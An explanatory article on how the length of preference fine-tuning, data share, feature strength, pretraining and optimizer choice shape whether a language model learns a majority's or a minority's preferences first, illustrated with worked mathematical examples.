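# Training length and whose values a fine-tuned model learns first

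## What is being trained, and what "learned first" means

Large language models learn their behaviour in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, or post-training, developers train the same network on a much smaller set of example answers and human judgements, so that it answers questions in ways people like. But people disagree about which answers they like, and networks learn some patterns in a dataset sooner than others. Developers also tend to stop fine-tuning before the network has fitted everything in the data. So the length of training might affect whose preferences the finished model reflects.

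Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. In each, an annotator read a question and picked the better of two answers. Ninety percent of the annotators favour answers that make a firm recommendation, and ten percent favour answers that lay out the options and leave the choice to the reader. The developer trains a model on these comparisons and saves a copy every 200 steps. The 90/10 split alone isn't enough to predict what kind of answer each copy will produce. The copies could produce a 90/10 mixture from the first one onward, firm recommendations at first with the other style appearing later, or only firm recommendations however long the training runs.

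### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers (billions of them in a language model). Training also needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs fit the data badly. Gradient descent works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

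$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. Each update is called a step. A step normally uses a small random batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

With batches of 16, the 10,000 comparisons make 625 steps per epoch. By the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), at step 200, the model has trained on roughly 2,880 comparisons from the majority and 320 from the minority. It takes until about step 1,800, almost three epochs in, to train on 2,880 from the minority, and most of those are repeats. Real runs are often longer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained on about 77,000 comparisons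 for two epochs in batches of 16, a total of 9,578 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

Developers usually track the loss on both the training examples and a held-out set that the model doesn't train on. If held-out loss starts to rise while training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, meaning that it is memorising particular examples. Early stopping means ending the run at that point or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Runs are often short anyway. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that the most common practice when training models on comparisons is to train for one epoch, to avoid overfitting.

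If the held-out set has the same 90/10 split as the training data, the majority's comparisons count for 90% of the score used to decide when to stop training. A ten-point gain in accuracy on the minority's comparisons then raises overall accuracy by one point, and a loss of just over one point on the majority's comparisons cancels that gain.

### The training objectives

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model assigns to that answer, the loss is

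$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to make the example answers more probable. It uses the pretraining loss on different data, except that, as Lambert notes, developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns only to produce the answers. This stage involves no comparisons between answers, so a majority preference can enter only through the style and content of the examples.

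Comparisons need a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$, and sets the probability that someone prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. A reward model is a network that learns these scores by minimising $-\log P$ over the annotators' choices.

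Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the language model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The model is trained to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

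Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

$h_w$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

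In words: raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with where the reference model put them.

Under the reward-model and DPO losses, each comparison pushes on the weights in proportion to how wrong the model still is about it, and this affects the order of learning. Suppose the minority supplies a tenth of the comparisons, and the model now gives 95% probability to the majority's choices but only 50% to the minority's. Ignoring differences in how strongly each example moves the weights, the majority's total push is about 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the minority's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The minority's comparisons can therefore drive more than half of the update, but only after the model has mostly fitted the majority's, and only if the two sets call for different changes.

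### Measuring values, and dating them

Nobody can yet read a model's values directly from its weights, so researchers infer them from its outputs. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five free-form answers per question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each of these three stances across its answers.

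The other common measure is a choice between fixed answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans (Democrats and Republicans, for instance) had different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures of the two and counted the questions on which the trained model matched each group, $n_1$ and $n_2$. Their agreement score is

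$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

One group's share of the data ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions that the training data covered, models generally ended up favouring the larger group by more than its share. So after training on a 90/10 split, a 90/10 mixture of the two groups' values looks like a poor guess for the result, at least for models that answer directly. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

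Scores like this use each group's majority answer, so a 55/45 split inside a group counts the same as 95/5. The agreement score also drops answers that match neither group, so a model that matches one group on 45 of 100 questions and the other on 5 gets 0.9, the same as a model that matches them on 90 and 10.

Forcing a choice also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of those two answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Such indifference makes it hard to date a change in values. If only the top answer counts, a model whose probability for an answer rises from 49% to 51% between two checkpoints will appear to have changed its preference.

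A model's answers also may not predict its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model endorses in the abstract, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete scenarios. The two can differ, and how much they differ depends heavily on how the questions are asked. For one large Llama model, Mahajan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer. Economists can check people's stated preferences against what they pay. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this check has no direct analogue for language models, because it requires a respondent with something at stake. "A model's values" is therefore shorthand for regularities in its outputs under a particular kind of questioning.

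The learning time of a preference is the number of steps until the model reaches a stated level of accuracy or loss on it. The choice of level matters a good deal, because the minority in the example might reach 60% accuracy only slightly after the majority and never reach 95%. Bhatia and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by measuring drift time, the fraction of a training phase that passes before a stance comes close to its eventual peak or low point. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Nearly all of the change therefore came in the first tenth of training. A stance that barely moves can also have a short drift time, so drift time means little without the size of the shift.

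### What could make a preference slow to learn

A preference's share of the data is the most obvious candidate for what determines how early the model learns it. At the start of DPO, every comparison has the same weight in the loss, so if 90% of comparisons reflect one preference and 10% reflect another, the first has roughly nine times as much influence on the model.

Greater separability can offset a smaller share of the training data. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, trained a model with DPO to accept some statements and reject others. They defined separability, which they call distinguishability, as the distance between the average internal representations of the accepted and rejected statements. Loss fell faster for behaviours with a larger distance. They also derived a formula for how much the first update helps each of several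 behaviours learned together, counting all behaviours equally. If we instead weight the formula by share, and the two preferences lie in unrelated directions of the representation, the initial learning speed is roughly proportional to the share times the square of the distance. A minority preference three times as separable would then initially be learned about as fast as a majority preference nine times as common.

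Then there is how far the pretrained model already leans towards a preference. Rafailov and colleagues give the model that KL-penalised training is aiming for:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The reference model's probabilities stay in the product. If the SFT model is four times as likely to give a firm recommendation as to use the other style, the other style's reward must be higher by $\beta \ln 4$, about $1.4\beta$, for the two to become equally likely.

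Reward models also inherit leanings. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, on identical data with identical settings. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. On the 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the difference between these two families took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) likewise finds that one component of measured bias stays near its pretrained level throughout later post-training, while another grows at every stage.

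Share, separability and prior leaning are hard to pull apart outside controlled experiments. A view that is rare among annotators is probably rare in pretraining text too, so its late arrival could have either cause. (Networks also tend to fit smooth and simple patterns before intricate ones, known as spectral bias and simplicity bias, which may be part of why some preferences take longer.)

### Whether the prompt shows whose preference applies

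One detail missing from the 90/10 example may matter more than any of these properties: whether anything in the prompt distinguishes the two groups.

If the prompt shows which group a comparison came from, one model can learn both groups' preferences. For example, the minority's questions might all concern medical decisions or carry a country label, and the model can then learn to give firm recommendations for some prompts and a list of options for others. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the country labels in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in many countries, to train a reward model for a particular minority. The method first discards the minority's comparisons that a general reward model already gets right, treating them as generic. This reduces the data needed for training, but the remaining comparisons make the minority look more unusual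 than it is.

Now suppose that both groups ask the same questions and nothing marks who is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotators' judgements but isn't an input to the model. It gives the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the information. Because the reward model's only inputs are the request and the response, it learns a single ordering of the possible answers, which averages the two groups' preferences and doesn't show that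 they disagree.

Whose values the model learns first may therefore depend on whether the prompt shows whose preference applies. If it does, the question is largely one of timing, and a later checkpoint may well represent the minority better. Under hidden context, the model can learn the majority's answer first and still give it at the end of training, and more training on the same objective won't teach it the minority's. Accuracy on the minority's training comparisons may still rise late in a long run, because a large network can memorise individual examples, but there is no reason to expect the same gain on held-out questions. Real datasets probably contain a mix of both cases, since the topic or phrasing of a question often gives partial clues about who is asking.

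## Why gradient descent learns some patterns before others

If the prompt shows whose preference applies, one model could learn both groups' preferences, but it won't learn them at the same rate. A short linear algebra argument explains much of the difference. The argument is exact for linear models, a close approximation for extremely wide networks, and a rougher one for the networks that developers fine-tune.

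### A learning speed for each direction

Take a model with $n$ training examples. Let $u$ be the list of its outputs, $y$ the list of targets and $r = u - y$ the errors, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. The gradient is then $J^\top r$. One step changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top r$, which changes the outputs by about $-\eta JJ^\top r$. After the step, the errors are

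$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\, r_t, \qquad H = JJ^\top$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ measures how far a step on example $j$ moves the output on example $i$. It is large when the two examples depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they have nothing in common.

Each eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of errors across the examples that a step shrinks without changing its shape. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ sets how much it shrinks. If $c_k$ is the amount of error along eigenvector $k$, then

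$$c_k(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_k)^t\, c_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}\, c_k(0)$$

Removing 99% of the error in one direction takes about $4.6/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps (4.6 is $\ln 100$), so a direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue needs a hundred times as many steps. A higher learning rate speeds up every direction by the same factor, but once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2 for the direction with the largest eigenvalue, the error there grows instead of shrinking.

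In a linear model $J$ never changes and this result is exact. In a neural network $J$ changes as the weights move, but in a very wide network it changes so little that $H$ stays close to a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved the result for wide two-layer networks. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) extended it to deeper networks, but the proof needs a width that grows with at least the 24th power of the number of training examples. No one trains networks that wide in practice, so only experiments can show how well the result describes ordinary networks.

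Arora and colleagues compared true and randomly shuffled labels on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). The true labels lay mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, the shuffled labels did not, and gradient descent fitted the true labels faster. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) also reports that labels in real datasets align with the large-eigenvalue directions. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) offers this alignment as a plausible reason why large networks learn corrupted labels much more slowly than clean ones. The alignment also partly explains why early stopping works, since much of what the network hasn't yet fitted is noise. But if a rare preference also lies along small-eigenvalue directions, early stopping prevents the network from learning that preference too.

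### Two groups with shares of 95% and 5%

Suppose two groups supply 95% and 5% of the examples, and their preferences depend on orthogonal features, so a step on one group's examples doesn't change the model's outputs for the other group. Each group then has its own eigenvector, and the model learns a group's preferences at a speed equal to the group's share of the data times the square of its feature's strength. The strength is squared because a stronger feature produces a larger gradient and also makes each weight change move the output further. The example works out as follows, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

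| Pattern | Share | Squared strength | Speed | Learned at $t = 4.85$ | Time to 99% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 99% | 4.85 |
| Minority | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 21.5% | 92.1 |
| Minority with a stronger feature | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 99.2% | 4.61 |

With equal strengths, the model has learned 99% of the majority's pattern at $t = \ln 100 / 0.95 \approx 4.85$, but only about 21.5% of the minority's. By then the average loss has fallen by 97%, so a developer who watches only the average has little reason to continue training. The minority's pattern takes 19 times as long to reach 99%.

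Now raise the minority's squared strength 20-fold, which means a feature about 4.5 times as strong. The model then learns the minority's pattern slightly before the majority's. Rarity alone therefore doesn't fix the order. (The product of share and squared strength is the same one that came out of Im and Li's formula for DPO, with separability as the strength.)

The majority's head start also depends on its examples all pushing the model in the same direction. If the 95% consists of nineteen unrelated patterns with 5% each, the model learns each of them at the same speed as the minority's pattern. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, point out that in the extreme case where every example is orthogonal to every other, gradient descent fits common and rare classes equally fast. A model can therefore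 learn a small group's one consistent preference faster than a large group's many different ones.

How much strength it takes to offset rarity depends on the model and the loss. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that classifiers use and that the reward-model and DPO losses resemble. They assumed that every example in a class is identical, and found that the ratio of the two classes' learning times is roughly

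$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} \approx \frac{\|x_1\|}{\|x_2\|} \cdot \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the first class's share and $\|x_k\|$ is the size of the input for class $k$. The 95/5 split again gives a factor of 19 when the inputs are the same size. But size now enters without the square, so the minority would need a feature 19 times as strong to catch up, where the linear model requires only about 4.4 times.

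### Why learning can come in stages

In the linear model, the slow pattern makes steady progress while the fast one finishes. Networks with several layers can separate the learning of the two patterns much more sharply. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training isn't linear, because the layers' weights multiply each other.

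They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with a strength $s$. For a network with one hidden layer, the amount $u$ that the network has learned of a mode follows

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is proportional to $u$ itself, so a mode that starts near zero stays there for a long time and then rises quickly. The time to learn it is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

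If two modes with strengths 1 and 0.25 both start at 0.001, the network has learned only about 7% of the weak mode when it has learned 99% of the strong one. In the linear model, a direction learned at a quarter of the speed would be 68% learned when the faster one reached 99%. A checkpoint of a network that starts from small weights can therefore contain nearly all of one pattern and very little of another that is a quarter as strong.

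Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs and initial weights that keep the modes separate. In simulations from small random weights, the curves were close to the formula, even for one nonlinear network, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. They also described how a network whose hidden layer has fewer units than the data has modes learns only the strongest modes, however long it trains.

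*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a similar result to pretraining. In its two-layer linear model, features that matter only for a specialised task are too weak for the network to learn from general data. Mixing some of the specialised data into pretraining makes them strong enough to learn. A developer's choice of pretraining data can therefore determine which features fine-tuning can build on.

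### Smooth is not the same as common

Another line of work measures patterns by their frequency. Here, frequency means how rapidly a function's output changes as its input changes, not how often a pattern occurs in the data.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. In a version with MNIST digits and high-frequency noise in the targets, the network had fitted the clean signal after about 200 steps and picked up the noise later. The order of learning is an experimental result; they proved only how fast the high-frequency components of such a network must shrink given the size of its weights.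 Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, later measured the same bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Basri and colleagues separated the two meanings by varying both. For inputs on a circle, they proved that the number of steps needed to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{p}$$

where $p$ is the density of training data in the sparsest region. When they trained a network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the speeds of learning came out at 1:1.96:3.89.

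By this formula, a network trained on 19 times the data in a region can learn a wave there with about 4.4 times the frequency in the same training time. For higher dimensions, they conjectured the formula $\kappa^d/p$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, 19 times the data would offset only a 34% higher frequency, so a pattern's complexity would affect training time far more than its rarity. On an ordinary sphere, though, they measured only a threefold difference in speed for a fourfold difference in density, which is less than the conjecture predicts. They attributed the shortfall to sampling.

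They also noted a consequence for early stopping. Suppose the true signal is smooth everywhere and the labels contain high-frequency noise. By the time the network has learned the signal where data is sparse, it has already started to fit the noise where data is dense. In their example, the network took 40 epochs to fit the sparse region well, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency component in the dense region. No single stopping point suits both regions, and a score averaged over all the data will favour the dense one.

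How rare a preference is and how intricate it is can vary separately. If 5% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer, their preference is rare but follows a simple rule. The other 95% follow a more intricate rule if they want detail in legal questions, brevity in casual ones and something else when the user sounds upset. A minority's preference is both rare and high-frequency when it takes the form of scattered exceptions. For example, if most prompts call for a firm recommendation but a few very similar ones call for a list of options, the function has to change sharply around those few examples. Both their rarity and the sharp change make the preference slow to learn.

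In natural data, simple patterns may be frequent so often that experiments can't easily separate the effects of simplicity and frequency. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the data, and that the world (or the way people collect data) happens to make simple patterns frequent. It also warns against treating spectral bias as the whole of simplicity bias. Networks tend to learn differences in averages before correlations, and correlations before more complex statistics, which is an ordering by statistical complexity rather than wave frequency. Language models show something similar early in pretraining, when their predictions first reflect how common each word is and soon afterwards which words tend to follow which.

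### Simple rules first, and exceptions later

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested simplicity bias without using waves. They trained networks to sort images into two classes and measured how much of each network's success a linear classifier could account for. The measure is the information that the network's predictions carry about the true label, minus the information they still carry once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

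On one CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance when the network first matched it. A random classifier with the same accuracy accounted for only 31%, so the overlap doesn't come just from both being right fairly often. The network went on to learn more than any linear classifier could, but the part of its performance that the linear classifier explained stayed level, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The paper proves that networks retain a simple solution in this way, but only for a simplified model. It also conjectures that the pattern continues past the linear stage, with each phase adding more complex parts, and gives some evidence for this.

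If preference training works the same way, an early checkpoint would apply the simplest widely useful rule to everyone, and later training would add exceptions. This would help a minority whose preferences are exceptions, because a longer run would add those preferences without undoing the majority's rule.

The number of examples, as well as the length of training, may affect whether a model learns the exceptions at all. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, so a more complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the rule's own description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minority's rule takes 200 bits to describe and saves one bit on each minority example. Including the rule shortens the total description only when there are more than 200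 minority examples, which means more than 4,000 examples in all if the minority's share is 5%. With fewer examples, the best compression leaves the rule out. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the dataset grew, in the order the theory predicted. This result is about which features networks use at different dataset sizes, not the order of learning within one run.

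### When one pattern starves another

So far, each pattern has had its own examples. If two patterns appear in the same examples, learning the faster one can keep the model from learning the slower one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this gradient starvation. Once the model can use an easy feature to classify an example correctly, that example's gradient shrinks under both cross-entropy and the DPO loss, so its other features get little further training.

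In one analysis, every example in a class has one feature, and only a fraction $\lambda$ also has a second. Both features identify the class perfectly. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99% confident about the class, its confidence on an example with only the second feature is at most 61%. Training on to 99.99% raises that limit to 72%. By the same formula, 99% confidence on the second feature would require odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1 on the first. More training would get there in principle, but the log-odds grow more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so no real run would last long enough.

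In one experiment, researchers trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures. The network reached 100% accuracy on altered test images but only 43.2% on the original test images, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still contained the features that distinguish cats from dogs, but brightness alone was enough to reduce the loss.

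Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general proof for a network in the kernel regime with a penalty on large weights. When two features are coupled, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the network's *final* response to the weaker one. Because this result describes the end of training, training for longer doesn't avoid the effect. In a small two-dimensional example, they shifted the data just enough for a straight line to separate the two classes, and the network stopped using the vertical feature. Replacing the penalty on the network's weights with one on the size of its outputs restored its use of that feature, but longer training, Adam, dropout and several other standard changes did not.

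Starvation can occur only when the majority's feature also appears in the minority's examples. It can't occur in the 95/5 example, where the two don't overlap and the minority's examples keep contributing to the gradient until the model fits them. It becomes a risk when the majority's rule happens to give the right answer on the minority's examples. Suppose that a minority values careful sourcing and that well-sourced answers tend to be longer. A model that has learned the majority's preference for length will already get most of the minority's comparisons right, so it will learn little from them about sourcing. Its accuracy on the minority will look good until it is tested on short answers with good sources.

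### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these results concern networks trained from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many features, and this changes which patterns count as simple.

The fixed-$H$ picture describes fine-tuning if the model's gradients stay close to what they were before fine-tuning began. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* on 14 language tasks, using models pretrained to fill in missing words. Fine-tuning often followed the fixed-$H$ picture when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank. When they attached a new classifier to the model instead, the kernel performed poorly.

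Where the picture holds, $H$ and the order of learning both come from the pretrained model's gradients. A rule such as "give options, not advice, in medical questions" is complicated when written as a function of the letters in a prompt. But a pretrained model very likely already has a feature for medical questions, in which case the rule may lie along one large-eigenvalue direction. The model could therefore learn one minority preference quickly because it matches a distinction the model already makes, and learn an equally common one slowly because it cuts across the model's categories.

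Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out the effect on the final solution for a very simple type of network, the diagonal linear network, which has a separate path for each input. In one regime, fine-tuning settles on the solution that fits the data while minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|}$$

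where $\beta_i$ is the fine-tuned weight on feature $i$ and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained one. If two features explain the new data equally well and pretraining left one of them ten times as large, the solution puts about 91% of the weight on the larger. Other regimes depend less on pretraining, and the scale of the initial weights determines which regime applies. Anguita and colleagues proved a trade-off between the two: a network can't get the full benefit of its pretrained features and also have the strongest preference for solutions that use only a few features. They trained each network to zero error, so their results describe where fine-tuning ends and not the order in which it gets there.

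Fine-tuning can still learn new features in some cases. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, for two-layer networks, a particular fine-tuning procedure can learn a feature that pretraining missed while leaving the existing ones intact. The number of examples it needs grows linearly with the number of input dimensions, however many features the network already has.

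All of this evidence is indirect as a guide to preference training. Malladi and colleagues used tasks with one right answer, and the proofs about pretraining cover two-layer networks. The safest thing to carry over is the form of the result: learning speed depends on how many examples push in a direction and how strongly the model responds in that direction, and pretraining determines much of the strength of that response.

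### What the optimizer does to rarity

The derivation also assumed plain gradient descent, but developers generally train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. As a result, a weight with small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped the words by how common they were. Plain gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. They reproduced the gap with images by adding about 10,000 classes of five examples each to the ten MNIST digits. Gradient descent barely improved on the rare classes, which made up half the data. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so small batches missing rare examples didn't cause the gap.

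They also proved a result for a simplified problem in which all the examples of a class are identical and no two classes overlap. They used sign descent as a stand-in for Adam. It moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. For a class with share $\pi$, gradient descent reduces the loss as $1/(\pi t)$, so a class 19 times rarer takes 19 times as long to reach the same loss. Sign descent reduces the loss exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on $\pi$. In the 95/5 example with equal strengths, sign descent would learn both patterns at the same time.

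That result probably overstates how much Adam helps a model learn a minority preference. Each rare word has its own row of weights in the model's output layer, so Adam can scale up the updates to those weights separately. But a minority preference may share its weights with the majority's. Adam then rescales the combined gradient from both groups' comparisons, and the minority still contributes only a small part of it.

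Batch size also matters. If each group has its own weight and each step uses the whole dataset, Adam's early updates to the two weights are the same size on average. With batches of 16, the majority's updates average about 1.5 times the size of the minority's, because the minority's gradient is often zero and occasionally large, which raises the running average that Adam divides by. With one example per step, the ratio is about 4.4, still well below 19.

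Newer optimizers can also change how evenly a model learns different patterns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows that sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, learns the main directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent when training transformers. Muon evens out the strengths of the different directions in each weight matrix's update. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found that Muon learns features in parallel when each step uses the whole dataset. Small batches restored the one-at-a-time order, because once gradients are small compared with the noise, the average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. Their experiments included large language models. Switching optimizer or changing the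 batch size may therefore change how far rare patterns lag behind common ones, even with the same data and number of steps.

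## Mathematical models of a majority and a minority trained together

In the 95/5 example, each group had its own feature, so training on one group's examples never changed the model's outputs for the other. Real groups share most of a model's weights, so a training step that helps one group can help or harm the other. Two mathematical analyses of shared training suggest opposite risks in choosing when to stop. In one, the minority catches up only if training runs well past the point where average performance looks good. In the other, a minority can lead early and fall behind later.

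### The minority as a small correction

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the training loss into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta)$$

$L_1$ is the sum of the losses on the majority's examples divided by the total number of examples, and $L_0$ is the same quantity for the minority's examples. A model that minimises $L_1$ alone is called *stereotypical*, because the minority has no influence on it, and one that minimises the full loss is called *representative*.

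Their main theorem bounds the distance between the two. Let $\tau$ be an upper limit on the minority's gradient and on its curvature (how fast the gradient changes as the weights move). Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the majority's curvature wherever the majority's gradient is small. If $\tau$ is less than an eighth of $\delta$, and some further conditions hold, then each stereotypical model has exactly one representative partner, and their weights differ by at most

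$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

This is because, at a distance $r$ from the majority's minimum, the majority's gradient pulls the weights back with a strength of about $\delta r$, while the minority's gradient never exceeds $\tau$. The two balance at a distance of roughly $\tau/\delta$, and the factor of 4 leaves room for the approximation. Since $L_0$ accounts for the minority's share, $\tau$ falls as the minority shrinks. But for linear regression, the bound depends on both the ratio of the groups' sizes and how much the minority's inputs vary compared with the majority's.

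A similar argument shows where training on everybody also reduces the majority's loss. The full gradient is the sum of the two groups' gradients, so a small step can fail to reduce the majority's loss only if the minority's gradient is at least as large as the majority's. This happens only within $2\tau/\delta$ of a point where the majority's gradient is zero. Everywhere else, reducing the total loss reduces the majority's loss too. But for linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues proved that there can be a large region where reducing the total loss increases the minority's loss.

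The minority may still gain a lot outside that small region, as one of the paper's examples shows. The model has a single weight $x$, the majority's loss is $x^2/2$, and the minority's is $0.01(x-1)^2/2$. Training starts at $x=-2$ with a learning rate of 0.01. It takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotypical model at $x=0$, and the minority's loss falls by 89% on the way, because increasing $x$ lowers both groups' losses. The representative model is at $x \approx 0.0099$. Covering 99% of that remaining distance takes about 455 more steps, and covering all of it would cut the minority's loss by only 2%. Training on the total loss will never reach the minority's own optimum at $x=1$. A model can therefore be "representative", in the sense that the minority's examples counted in the loss, without serving the minority well.

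Bachoc and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the catch-up time. If training passes exactly through a stereotypical model, then closing all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining distance takes at least

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the full loss and time is the number of steps times the learning rate. This is a weak bound. It doesn't depend on the minority's share, and at a learning rate of $1/\Lambda$ it requires only about five steps to get within 1%. Long delays come from directions with low curvature, which correspond to the small eigenvalues in the earlier derivation, and the bound gives no estimate of how long those delays are.

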